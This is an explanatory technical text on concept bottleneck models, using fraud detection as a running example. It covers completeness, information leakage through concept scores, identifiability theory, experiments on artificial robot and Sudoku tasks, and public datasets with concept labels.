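½ + ½ Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> |E[*h*(*x*) | *c* = ℓ]| · P(*c* = ℓ)

where *h*(*x*) is the decision and both it and the concept are coded as +1 or −1. In the example, the average decision is +0.5 when the email is suspicious and −0.5 when it is not, so the formula gives ½ + ½ × 0.5 = 75%, as before.

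Accuracy is an especially poor basis for completeness when the outcome is rare. Suppose 1.5% of payments are fraudulent, and a concept is present in 1% of payments, of which 40% are fraudulent. The best guess is "legitimate" whether or not the concept is present, so knowing the concept leaves accuracy at 98.5%, and completeness is 0. But flagging every payment with the concept would catch 27% of the fraud at a false positive rate of only 0.6%. For fraud, it makes more sense to train a classifier on the true concept labels and measure its recall at a fixed false positive rate, or to estimate the mutual information.

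### How a missing concept gets into the scores

The information limit applies to true concept values, but in practice, a model computes its concept scores from the whole input. The scores can therefore contain any information in the input, including the value of a concept that nobody listed.

Suppose the taxonomy in the example has no concept for a suspicious device. The delivery score is exactly 0 or 1, and the email score is

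ĉ<sub>email</sub> = 0.1 + 0.7 *c*<sub>email</sub> + 0.1 *c*<sub>device</sub>

This gives 0.8 or 0.9 when the email is suspicious and 0.1 or 0.2 when it is not. With a cutoff of 0.5, the model is always right about the email. But 0.8 and 0.9 differ only because of the device. A decision layer that predicts fraud whenever ĉ<sub>email</sub> + 0.7 ĉ<sub>delivery</sub> exceeds 0.85 gets all eight combinations of the three concepts right, although the two listed concepts allow only 75% accuracy.

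Two payments each have a suspicious email and a normal delivery. One comes from a suspicious device, so its total is 0.9 and the model rejects it. The other has a total of 0.8 and the model accepts it. The explanation for both decisions is "suspicious email". If an analyst confirms the email concept on the accepted payment by entering a 1, the total rises to 1 and the model rejects a legitimate payment, even though she only agreed with the model's prediction.

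The information about the device in the email score is leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn leakage into a number for each concept, the concepts-task leakage score:

CTL<sub>i</sub> = max(0, [*I*(ĉ<sub>i</sub>; *y*) − *I*(*c*<sub>i</sub>; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

The true email concept provides 0.19 bits about the outcome, and the email score provides 0.5 bits because it also reveals the device. The leakage is the difference, 0.31 bits. A negative difference would mean that the model had learned the concept poorly, so the formula sets it to zero. Leakage also inflates the completeness score if a developer calculates completeness from the model's scores. In this example, the completeness score would be 1 even though the list lacks a third of the concepts.

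Joint training tends to produce such scores when a concept is missing. With true values for the two listed concepts, the decision loss is zero for half of the payments and ln 2 for the rest, an average of 0.347. If the model gives the email concept scores of 0.98 and 0.99 when it is present, and 0.01 and 0.02 when it is absent, the email loss is only 0.015. A decision layer with large enough weights can use those differences to bring the decision loss close to zero. With equal weights on the concepts and the decision, the total loss drops from 0.173 to about 0.004. Giving the concepts more weight reduces the pressure to leak, but smaller differences between the scores would add even less to the email loss.

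If the device were on the list, the decision loss could reach zero without any leakage. Even with a complete list, though, the decision layer may be too simple for the task. For example, a weighted sum with a single cutoff cannot express the rule that exactly one of the card and the delivery address is foreign. Parisini and colleagues point out that training can then compensate for what the decision layer cannot compute by changing what the concept scores contain.

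Sequential training removes this pressure, but the concept probabilities still carry the information. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a concept's probability depends on how far the case lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". A delivery to an empty house might get 0.99 and a delivery to a hotel 0.90, and a decision layer trained afterwards can use the difference.

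Mahinpei and colleagues also tested the majority rule with artificial data. A network given two true concepts had 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875, as in the table above, while a jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Their appendix gives the highest possible accuracy with two concepts as about 83%, but the correct figure is 75%, because the missing concept decides half of the cases and a guess is right in half of those.

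Parisini and colleagues describe how this could matter in medicine. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts that pathologists read from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts do not cover. If the grade score comes to encode the spread, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the model's information about the spread.

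### Forcing the scores to 0 or 1

Rounding the email score turns both 0.8 and 0.9 into 1. The decision layer can then no longer detect the device, so accuracy falls to the 75% that the listed concepts allow. Parisini and colleagues define models with independent training and 0/1 scores as free of leakage.

Without independent training, a model could still pass on information by getting concepts wrong. It could output "suspicious email" exactly when a payment is fraudulent, which would make every decision correct but the email concept wrong for a quarter of payments. No other scheme with two 0/1 scores reaches 100% decision accuracy with concept errors on fewer payments, because the model has to change at least one concept in half of the cases where email and delivery disagree. Measuring concept accuracy would reveal these errors, but it would not flag the scores of 0.8 and 0.9, which have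 perfect concept accuracy.

A long list of concepts can also predict well when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues created yes-or-no concepts by dividing images along random planes, and found that enough of them together predicted whether a handwritten digit was even. Many yes-or-no answers can identify a case quite precisely, whatever the questions are. High accuracy therefore does not show that each concept is a sensible reason for the decision, even when concept scores are rounded to yes or no.

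Rounding can also reduce accuracy when the list is complete. If the model gives one delivery a score of 0.51 and another 0.99, both scores round to 1, and the decision layer treats the deliveries as equally suspicious. Rounding therefore removes legitimate information about uncertainty along with any leaked information.

Parisini and colleagues recommend checking whether the concept list is adequate before building the model. The developer trains several classifiers on the true concept labels, starting with a linear one. If only the linear classifier does badly, the decision layer needs to be more flexible. If even complex classifiers do badly, the list is probably incomplete. If no further concepts are available, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task does not suit a concept-based approach with that data. This advice is sensible for medicine, but a payment firm might reasonably keep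 the more accurate model and tell its analysts that the explanations are partial.

### Sampling error with rare concepts

All of these checks need concept labels. Forest, Rombach and Fink (2024), in *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models*, expect such labels to be scarce in industry. Their concepts are worn engine parts, and identifying them takes a costly inspection.

For a rare concept, the precision of an AUC estimate depends much more on the number of positive cases than on the size of the test set. Suppose experts label 561 test payments and find a concept in 2% of them, or about 11, and a model has an AUC of 0.70 for this concept. The AUC is calculated from 11 × 550 = 6,050 pairs of one payment with the concept and one without, but each of the 11 payments appears in 550 of those pairs. If just one of them moved from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC would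 drop by 1/11, from 0.70 to about 0.61.

The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation, gives the standard error of an AUC of *A* with *n*₁ positive and *n*₀ negative cases:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)

*Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) estimates how often two random positives both rank above the same negative, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) estimates how often one positive ranks above two random negatives. Here they are 0.538 and 0.576, so

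SE² = (0.21 + 0.48 + 47.47) / 6,050 = 0.0080

and the standard error is 0.089. A 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.87, which covers everything from a nearly useless concept detector to a good one. With so few positives, even this interval is rough.

Comparing two models is even harder. If each model's AUC has a standard error of 0.089 on its own set of test payments, the standard error of the difference is 0.089 × √2 = 0.126, and the difference must be about 0.25 to be statistically significant. Testing both models on the same payments helps, because a payment that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. If the correlation between their AUC estimates is 0.8, a difference of about 0.11 is enough. A typical improvement of 0.02 or 0.03 would not be significant in either case.

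For a concept present in 30% of the same 561 payments, the standard error of the AUC would be about 0.025. To reduce the rare concept's standard error to 0.03, experts would have to label nearly 4,900 random payments to find about 97 positive cases. They could find positives faster by labelling payments that a rule has flagged, but the AUC would then apply only to flagged payments and might be quite different for the rest.

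Testing many concepts also produces false discoveries. If we compare two equally good models on twelve concepts, using independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 46% chance that at least one difference will look significant.

### When data and labels determine the concepts

The sampling calculation concerns how well researchers can measure a concept. A separate body of theory deals with whether training can recover the right concept at all. Concepts are identifiable if every model that fits the data perfectly has the same concepts, apart from harmless differences such as order or scale.

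Decision labels alone are often not enough for a model to learn the intended concepts. In the majority example, a model could set its first concept to the fraud outcome, ignore the other two and fit the data perfectly. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call such a solution a joint reasoning shortcut and count how many a task allows. One of their tasks is to say whether the sum of two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 is odd. It allows 64 shortcuts if the developer supplies the rule for the sum, but about 100,000 if the model must also learn the rule.

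Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, in which each combination of true concepts always leads to the same predicted concepts, then every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended concepts and decision rule. The proof assumes that the input determines the true concepts without ambiguity and that the concepts determine the outcome. It also assumes that the decision layer never does better by spreading its probability over several combinations of concepts, which they report is true of popular designs.

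Fraud taxonomies fall well short of this. Two analysts can disagree about whether the same delivery is suspicious, and payments with identical concepts can have different outcomes. Assuming that the concepts determine the outcome means assuming that the list of concepts is complete, so the theorem gives no guarantee when concepts are missing.

Under these assumptions, labelling every concept in every case forces the model to learn the right concepts, but it does not determine which decision rule the model learns. If suspicious emails and suspicious IP addresses always occur together in the training data, the decision layer can use either one. If it uses only the IP address, correcting the email concept will not change the model's decision.

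Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, show that individual concepts can be identified without any concept labels if the data contain enough different classes. For example, comparing sharks with turtles separates the concepts that only sharks have from those that turtles have, and comparing other animals can split these groups into single concepts. The result assumes unlimited data and concepts that vary smoothly, are independent of each other within a class and can be fully recovered from the input.

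Bird datasets with 200 species offer many comparisons, but a fraud dataset usually has two classes. Comparing fraudulent with legitimate payments could at best separate the concepts found only in fraud as a group, not from one another. Yes-or-no concepts do not vary smoothly, and a gang that uses stolen cards may well use both strange emails and strange IP addresses, so these concepts would not be independent among frauds. Even where the theorem applies, someone still has to inspect and name the recovered concepts.

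Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) prove the result closest to the problem of scarce labels in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*. Their method uses unlabelled data to separate the underlying variables, then uses labelled cases only to match those variables to concepts. They prove that the estimation error in the matching step shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* with *n* labelled cases, and that the number of labelled cases required grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts.

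The theorem's constants are large, however. For twelve concepts that are each proportional to one variable, with noise half as large as the signal and correlations between the variables of at most 0.036, it takes about 65,000 labelled cases to guarantee a 95% chance that all twelve matches are correct. Doubling the list to 24 concepts raises this number by only about 12%. Far fewer labels may be enough in practice. Fokkema and colleagues report good results with few labels on artificial and image data, even when the first step had not fully separated the variables.

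For fraud, the theorem's assumptions are a bigger obstacle than its constants. It assumes that the first step has separated the variables perfectly and that each concept matches one variable or, in an extended version, a known group of them. In the simplest case, no two variables may have a correlation above 1/14 (about 0.07), but billing and delivery problems would often occur together. The theorem also assumes that concepts are numerical measurements with normally distributed noise, rather than an expert's yes-or-no answers.

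However, the method matches each concept separately, so omitting one need not prevent the others from being matched correctly. The missing concept might still be among the separated variables, but it would have no name.

Much less is known about what happens when no model of the chosen type can fit the data. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) brings many identifiability results under two general theorems and lists this case among topics for future work. A bottleneck with 0/1 scores and no concept for deceived customers is an example, because it cannot reproduce the pattern of fraud in the data.

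## Experiments in which the true concepts are known

When a concept model trained on real payments misses a fraud, its concept list may lack a concept, the labels may be wrong, or the model may have failed to detect a concept it was trained on. A developer can rarely tell which, because nobody knows the rule that makes a payment fraudulent. Researchers therefore generate artificial cases from a rule they wrote. They then know the true value of every concept and can remove one from the list while keeping everything else the same. They can also calculate the best accuracy that the remaining concepts allow.

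### Withholding one of three concepts

In the majority task of Mahinpei and colleagues, the outcome is positive when at least two of three concepts are present. A program draws three independent random numbers for each case, one per concept, and a concept is present when its number is positive. The model receives seven features computed from these numbers. An ordinary network without concepts reaches an AUC of 0.99 with these features, so they contain nearly all the information needed to predict the outcome.

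A jointly trained bottleneck with only two of the concepts predicted the outcome far better than the true values of those concepts allow. To find out how, the researchers used AUC to measure how well each unit's score ranked the cases by each concept. Because the concepts are independent, a score that reflects only its own concept should have an AUC of about 0.5 for the others. Each of the two scores had an AUC of 0.97 or more for its own concept, but also about 0.75 for the withheld concept.

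Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabelled unit to the model, hoping that it would encode the withheld concept and that the two labelled units no longer would. The labelled units' scores still predicted the withheld concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The extra unit's AUC for it averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, and the researchers conclude that the unit does not consistently align with the withheld concept.

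Despite that average, the extra unit may have learned the missing concept quite often, with high scores marking its presence in some runs and its absence in others. A unit unrelated to the concept would have an AUC near 0.5 in every run. If 0.4 is the standard deviation, many runs must have been near 0 or well above 0.5. An AUC of 0 means that the unit has learned the concept perfectly but gives low scores when the concept is present. Someone would still have to work out what the unit meant in each run before showing it to an analyst.

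The accuracy of the two-concept model depended on λ, the weight of the concept loss in training. With λ at 0.1 or below, accuracy was above 90%, although a model that uses only the two true concepts can reach at most 75%. With larger weights, accuracy dropped well below that of an ordinary network. A developer who chose λ by accuracy alone would pick a model that leaks.

Sequential training didn't prevent leakage either. In another experiment, a model classified handwritten digits as even or odd using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and a model using their true values could do no better than guessing. The sequentially trained model was right 69% of the time. Its scores for "is a 4" were higher for some digits than for others, and the decision layer used those differences.

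Minor design choices also changed how much information leaked, even with the same concept list. On a small artificial dataset with three concepts, the true concept labels predicted the outcome with 74.5% accuracy. A sequentially trained model reached 95.9% when its concept scores could be any number, and 89.5% when the network squeezed them into the range 0 to 1.

### Raising the weight on the concepts

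Parisini and colleagues repeated the majority task with slightly correlated concepts and added two sets of artificial images, one of bird photographs and one of skin images. They calculated the leakage score for each concept and the outcome, and also an interconcept leakage score, which measures how much more information two predicted concepts share than the two true concepts do.

The researchers first tested whether leakage scores detect anything that accuracy misses. In one dataset, each image shows a coloured object in a room, and six concepts determine which of twelve classes the image belongs to. Two models, trained with the weight λ set to 0.1 and 0.01, both predicted the concepts and the class almost perfectly. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. The model with λ = 0.1 stayed at 100% accuracy, but the model with λ = 0.01, which had relied on leakage,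 dropped to about 33%. The leakage scores distinguished the two models without this replacement.

To test incomplete lists, Parisini and colleagues removed between a third and four fifths of the concepts from each dataset. Classifiers trained on the true values of the remaining concepts were 66% to 84% accurate, compared with nearly 100% for the full lists. They then trained bottlenecks on the full and shortened lists with low, medium and high λ. The shortened list led to more leakage in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

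Models with shortened lists predicted the outcome about as accurately as models with full lists at the low weight, but their accuracy dropped at the high weight. Raising the weight can therefore help a developer detect gaps in a list. But it did not remove all leakage, even with full lists, and raising it too far disrupted training. On the majority task with λ at 10 or more, only three of five training runs reached 90% accuracy.

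### Glorps and Drents

These tasks withhold a concept from the list but leave many examples of it in the training data, so a network can still learn to use it. Skirzyński and colleagues built a task in which the properties missing from the list are also absent from the training data. A new type of fraud presents a similar problem, because analysts haven't named it and the training data contains no examples of it.

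The model sees small images of fictional robots and must classify each as a Glorp or a Drent. The robots differ in body parts such as the head, ears and feet. There are ten foot types, five pointy and five flat. Each robot gets a score:

- 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears
- 8 points for pointy feet
- minus 3 points for knees and minus 2 for elbows
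- minus 16.5 points for every robot, which makes the two classes equally common

The probability that the robot is a Glorp is σ(4.2 × score), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score of 0.5 gives 89%, and a score of 1.5 gives more than 99%. A classifier with access to every body part would be right 99% of the time.

The training images show only six of the ten foot types, but the test images show all ten equally often. The researchers compared two concept lists. The rule list has seven concepts, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. The annotators' list replaces that concept with one for each of the six foot types in the training images, for a total of twelve. The researchers assumed that people who had seen only those images would name the foot types they saw, but no annotators took part.

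The baseline, an ordinary network trained to predict the class directly from the image, was 88% accurate. The strict bottleneck's decision layer was a logistic regression trained on true concept values. The table gives the accuracy of each design before and after a simulated person with perfect knowledge corrected the concepts. This person corrected a robot's concepts only if doing so had a reasonable chance of changing the decision.

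| Design | Rule list, uncorrected | Rule list, all corrected | Annotators' list, uncorrected | Annotators' list, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

With the rule list, the strict bottleneck is less accurate than the ordinary network before any concepts are corrected, mainly because it cannot recognise some of them. Knees are so hard to see at this resolution that it detects them no better than chance. Correcting one concept per robot raises its accuracy to 91.8%, and correcting the rest adds almost nothing.

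With the annotators' list, corrections help about as much, but the model starts lower and never catches up with the ordinary network.

### Why no correction can supply an unlisted concept

Suppose one test robot has rounded flat feet and another has three-sided pointy feet. Neither type appears in the training images, so the annotators' list has no concept for either. The correct value of all six foot concepts is 0 for both robots. A person checking the entries would find nothing to correct, yet the decision layer has no information about whether the feet are pointy, which counts for more than any other feature.

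After all corrections, the bottleneck was right on 77% of the robots with unseen foot types and 92% of the others. The rule list, which lets a person enter "pointy", was right on 91% and 93%, respectively.

Because the rule is known, we can check whether a better decision layer would have helped. Elbows affect the score, but neither list includes them. Among robots with familiar feet, elbows decide the outcome for about 16%, and without them the best guess for that 16% is right only 55% of the time. This limits accuracy to about 93%, so even the rule list is not quite complete.

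For robots with unseen feet, the model lacks both the elbows and the foot shape. The class is still practically certain for the 37.5% of robots that have none, one, four or five of the features worth 6 points. For the others, the best guess is right about 64% of the time. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 37.5% + 62.5% × 64%, or about 77%, which is what the researchers measured.

Four in ten test robots have unseen feet, so the limit for the whole test set is 0.4 × 77% + 0.6 × 93%, or about 87%. No decision layer that uses only the correct values of the annotators' concepts could match the ordinary network's 88%.

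### Why the more flexible designs did not close the gap

In principle, CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM could recover the shape of an unfamiliar foot from the image. But with the annotators' list, none of them outperformed the ordinary network, even after perfect corrections. Skirzyński and colleagues traced each failure to a different cause.

To test whether CEM's concept vectors contain the foot shape, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal values. A probe trained on robots with unseen feet could tell pointy from flat with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on robots with familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on unseen feet, depending on the training run. The vectors therefore contained the foot shape, but in a form that a classifier trained on familiar feet could not use reliably. CEM's decision layer had the same problem. In one run, switching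 from flat to pointy feet shifted the Glorp logit by 8.4 for familiar feet but only 0.1 for unseen feet.

In an earlier experiment that Parisini and colleagues cite, by contrast, a CEM stayed about as accurate on bird photographs after researchers removed 90% of the concepts, probably because the training photographs still showed the properties that the list no longer named. A CEM can compensate for missing concepts if the training data contain examples of them, but the robot task removes those examples too. The ordinary network, which has no concept list, also falls well short of 99%, probably in part because the feet are unfamiliar. The images are also too small to show the knees and elbows clearly.

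Parisini and colleagues found another problem with CEMs, which receive corrected concepts during training. On two of five datasets, the models learned to put more information about the outcome into the vector for a concept's true state than into the other vector. Corrections then improve the decision partly because they select the vector with more information about the outcome. A CEM that responds well to corrections may therefore still leak heavily.

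ProbCBM corrects concepts using fixed "present" and "absent" vectors, which it trains to match its concept detector. If the detector cannot recognise knees, the two vectors for knees end up nearly identical. Correcting the concept then replaces the information from the image with a vector that carries almost none. The model's accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.3% after up to three concepts per robot were corrected.

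That matters most when one class is rare. In a second version of the task, one robot in eight was a Drent. With the rule list, ProbCBM classified every robot as a Glorp, so it was 87.5% accurate but missed every Drent. Correcting one concept per robot made no difference, whereas it raised the strict bottleneck's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%. A fraud team would have the same problem with a model that is accurate on ordinary payments but whose predictions barely change when an analyst corrects a concept.

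When the researchers retrained ECBM with the annotators' list but without the concept terms in its loss, it became about 8 points more accurate. They conclude that learning an incomplete list made its shared image encoding less informative about the class. The rule list didn't have this effect, since ECBM was 87.3% accurate with it. But the two lists also differ in length and in how finely they divide the feet, so the missing foot types may not be the only cause. The retrained model also improved on robots with familiar feet.

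A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model's decisions depend on its concepts. With the annotators' list, ECBM's leakage score for concepts and outcome was 0.002, compared with 0.05 for the strict bottleneck and about 0.1 for CEM and ProbCBM. ECBM's concepts leak so little because its uncorrected decisions come from the image encoding.

### Concepts that software chose or labelled

Developers often let software produce the concept labels. One common tool is CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three automated versions of the robot task. In the first, CLIP labelled the annotators' concepts. In the second, a language model wrote the concepts. In the third, CLIP ranked single words to use as concepts.

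The bottleneck was 72% to 74% accurate with these concepts. Correcting all of them with their true values made it worse:

- with the annotators' concepts as labelled by CLIP, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6%
- with the concepts written by a language model, it fell from 72.7% to 64.1%
- with the single words, it fell from 74.2% to 68.4%

The first version is particularly informative because it uses the same list as the version that reached 85.7% after correction, and only the source of the labels differs. An analyst who carefully corrected this model would bring its accuracy close to chance.

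Most of the loss came from replacing the graded scores, and Skirzyński and colleagues attribute this to leakage. On the corrected robots, the CLIP-labelled bottleneck lost 11.3 percentage points when it received its own answers rounded to yes or no, and 14.7 when it received the true values. With each of the other two lists, the loss was the same in both cases.

On the rule list and the annotators' list with correct labels, the strict bottleneck lost no accuracy when given its own concept answers rounded to yes or no. Giving it the true values raised its accuracy by more than 25 points on the corrected robots. The other designs lost 11 to 16 points with their own rounded answers, even on the rule list. True values made up for that loss in CEM and ProbCBM, and almost did in ECBM. So these designs relied on more than the concepts' yes-or-no values, even with a good concept list and correct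 labels.

CEM's performance stayed between 83% and 85% when people corrected its automated concepts. The procedure selected only about 5% of robots for correction, because corrections could rarely have changed CEM's decisions, so this stability isn't evidence of robustness.

### An expert and a language model with the same average accuracy

All these corrections came from someone who is never wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues also simulated an expert who is right 80% of the time on each concept. They compared this expert with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a language model that answered questions about a larger version of each image. The language model also got about 80% of concepts right on average.

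With the expert, the strict bottleneck achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections bring, compared with 11% with the language model. On the rule list, the language model's corrections lowered accuracy slightly on average.

The difference came from the knees, which the language model got right only half the time. Knees are also the concept that most often needs correcting, because the bottleneck's own detector can't recognise them either. To confirm this, the researchers swapped the expert's and the language model's answers for knees and left the rest unchanged. With one correction per robot on the rule list, the expert's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 84.0%, and the language model's rose from 83.9% to 88.5%.

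Average accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose who corrects a model. A fraud team that wants a language model to check concepts should measure the language model's accuracy on the concepts that the fraud model most often gets wrong. The 42% may be too optimistic for people, because the simulated expert's mistakes are spread evenly over the concepts, whereas a real analyst may be unsure about the same deliveries that confuse the model. The 11% is specific to this language model, since a more capable one might recognise the knees.

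In a related test, Skirzyński and colleagues examined rules that developers impose on the decision layer, such as a doctor's requirement that a symptom never lower the risk of a disease. They did not allow knees to count against a robot being a Glorp. In the true rule, knees do count against it, so training set their weight to zero. Before any corrections, this made the model more accurate, because it no longer used a knee score that was mostly noise. But correcting every concept then improved accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, compared with about 8 without the constraint. Knees were still in the concept list and the explanation, but correcting that concept no longer affected the decision.

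### Sudoku and case coverage

The robot models decide every case. To study models that can abstain, Skirzyński and colleagues used images of completed Sudoku boards, half of them valid. A board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. These 27 conditions are the concepts, and they determine the outcome exactly, so taxonomy coverage is complete.

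The researchers set each model's abstention threshold on separate boards so that 99% of its decisions there were correct. On clear images, the strict bottleneck decided 80% of the test boards, while a network without concepts decided 3%. The designs with concepts varied so much between runs that their ranking means little, but all decided more than half of the boards.

The researchers suggest that the concept models did better because they learn the conditions separately from the rule that combines them. These models also have the advantage of learning from 27 concept labels per board as well as the outcome, and the bottleneck's concept detector has built-in groups for rows, columns and blocks, which the other network has to learn from 600 training boards. The result therefore shows the value of building in knowledge about the task, including but not limited to the concept labels.

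When the images were blurrier, the detectors' average accuracy on a condition dropped from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the bottleneck's case coverage dropped much further, from 80% to 59%. With 27 conditions, even rare errors affect many boards, and the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. If the errors were independent, those shares would be about 50% and 88%, but one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once, so errors cluster on the same boards.

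When a model abstained, a person could verify the most informative conditions instead of the whole board. The researchers measured the work saved as case coverage minus the average share of the 27 conditions that people checked per board. On clear images, the bottleneck saved 79.8% without checks, 81.9% with up to three checks per deferred board, and 74.5% with unlimited checks. On blurry images, three checks raised the figure from 58.8% to 66.6%. Human checks helped more where the detectors were weaker, and most of the benefit came from the first few checks.

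On clear images, the bottleneck still abstained on 42% of the boards it had deferred, even with all 27 conditions set to their true values. A single broken condition makes a board invalid, but the bottleneck's decision layer was a logistic regression, which adds up evidence. It gave boards with two broken conditions an 89% probability of being valid. A complete list of concepts with perfect values therefore does not guarantee full case coverage if the decision layer is unsuited to the rule.

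In this task, the developer could write the rule down. Skirzyński and colleagues did so in another test, where they flipped up to 30% of the training outcomes. The model with the written rule lost no accuracy, the one with a learned decision layer lost about 5 points, and the network without concepts lost about 20. A written rule should also work for checking whether a form is complete, which has the same structure, but fraud analysts have no such rule.

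### Applying the results to real decisions

Skirzyński and colleagues intend their tasks to diagnose models rather than rank them, and expect findings to carry over to real tasks that share the underlying mechanism. The mechanism behind the unseen feet applies to any strict bottleneck with an incomplete concept list. Corrections also lowered accuracy on real skin images and bird photographs when CLIP had labelled the concepts, but raised it when people had labelled them.

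The size of an effect is harder to transfer to real tasks, because the experimenters choose how common the missing property is. In the robot task, 40% of test cases have an unseen foot type, which lowers the highest possible accuracy from 93% to about 87%. If only 5% of robots had unseen feet, the limit would be about 92%, and a developer might never notice the gap. Developers can't use the robot results to estimate how often real payments involve a type of fraud that the taxonomy lacks.

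Artificial tasks also make the concepts unusually clear-cut. A robot either has knees or doesn't, and a program records which. When fraud analysts disagree about a concept, there may be no true value to correct the model with. The foot shape missing from the robot task's concept list is also visible in the image, so a better network could in principle learn to use it. But when a fraudster persuades a customer to make a payment herself, the payment data may contain no trace of the deception. The firm would then need new information as well as a new concept, perhaps by asking the customer.

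## Experiments on public datasets with concept labels

Public datasets contain real photographs, X-rays and reviews in which people have labelled the concepts. They include the unclear cases and labelling mistakes that artificial tasks leave out. But nobody knows the rule behind the outcome, so it is harder to tell why a model fails.

### The datasets and their labels

Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 on concept bottleneck models. Of these, 72 used CUB, a collection of bird photographs. The table lists the ten most common datasets and the faults they found in the concepts. "Noisy" means that annotators made mistakes or were unsure, and "missing" means that some values were never recorded. "No clear use" means that correcting a concept would serve no obvious practical purpose.

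| Dataset | Task | Cases | Concepts | Papers | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | Noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 37,322 | 85 | 22 | Noisy, missing, no clear use |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 202,599 | 40 | 21 | Noisy, subjective, no clear use |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | Noisy, subjective |
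| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | Subjective |
| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | Noisy, missing, subjective |
| OAI | Arthritis of the knee | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | Missing (noise not checked) |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 200 | 7 | 4 | Subjective |
| CEBaB | Restaurant ratings | 15,089 | 4 | 4 | Noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |
| DTD | Material texture | 5,640 | 47 | 4 | Subjective, no clear use |

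All five medical datasets have a clear use, but none of the three most popular datasets does. Nine of the ten datasets contain images and the other contains restaurant reviews, so none resembles a table of payments. Researchers adapted these datasets for concept models after others had built them for different purposes. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether any of the concept lists is complete.

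The bird and knee datasets that Koh and colleagues used in 2020 show how much label preparation matters. For each bird photograph, a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds had labelled 312 attributes. One worker might call a belly red and another call the same colour rufous, a reddish brown, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every crow got that label. They then kept the 112 attributes present in at least ten species. The vote removes many mistakes, but it also gives young birds and females the labels of the typical bird of their species, even if they look different.

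In the knee X-ray dataset, radiologists had assessed most concepts only in patients whose X-rays had at some point met the standard threshold for arthritis in at least one knee. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered a zero for everyone else. These zeros are assumptions, like the zeros a fraud model gets when no rule fires. They also made the two lowest grades of arthritis nearly impossible to separate by their concepts, so the researchers merged those grades.

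The knee data originally had 18 concepts. Koh and colleagues dropped eight of them, including cysts and calcium deposits, because at least 95% of the training X-rays did not show them. There were too few positive examples to learn these concepts, and including them made the predicted grades worse. Poor label coverage therefore led to poor taxonomy coverage, and the model's explanations can never mention cysts to a doctor. Under the same rule, a fraud team would have to drop any concept present in 5% of payments or fewer.

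### How accurate the first models were

The knee task was to predict an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues reported the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades. They measured the knee concepts in standard deviations, so a model that always predicted the average would have a concept error of about 1. For the birds, the table gives the share of wrong answers.

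| Model | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Parallel outputs | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The ordinary network had no concept outputs, so the researchers trained linear probes on its internal values to measure its concept errors. The probes did clearly worse than the bottlenecks on both tasks. If a developer already knows which concepts experts use, it is therefore better to train the model on them than to look for them afterwards.

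On the knee dataset, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the ordinary network. This dataset suits them because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, so the concept list was already close to complete. On the bird dataset, independent and sequential training lowered accuracy by six to seven percentage points. Joint training lowered it by only about two, but training on the decision can then change what the concept scores contain, so some of the recovered accuracy may be leakage.

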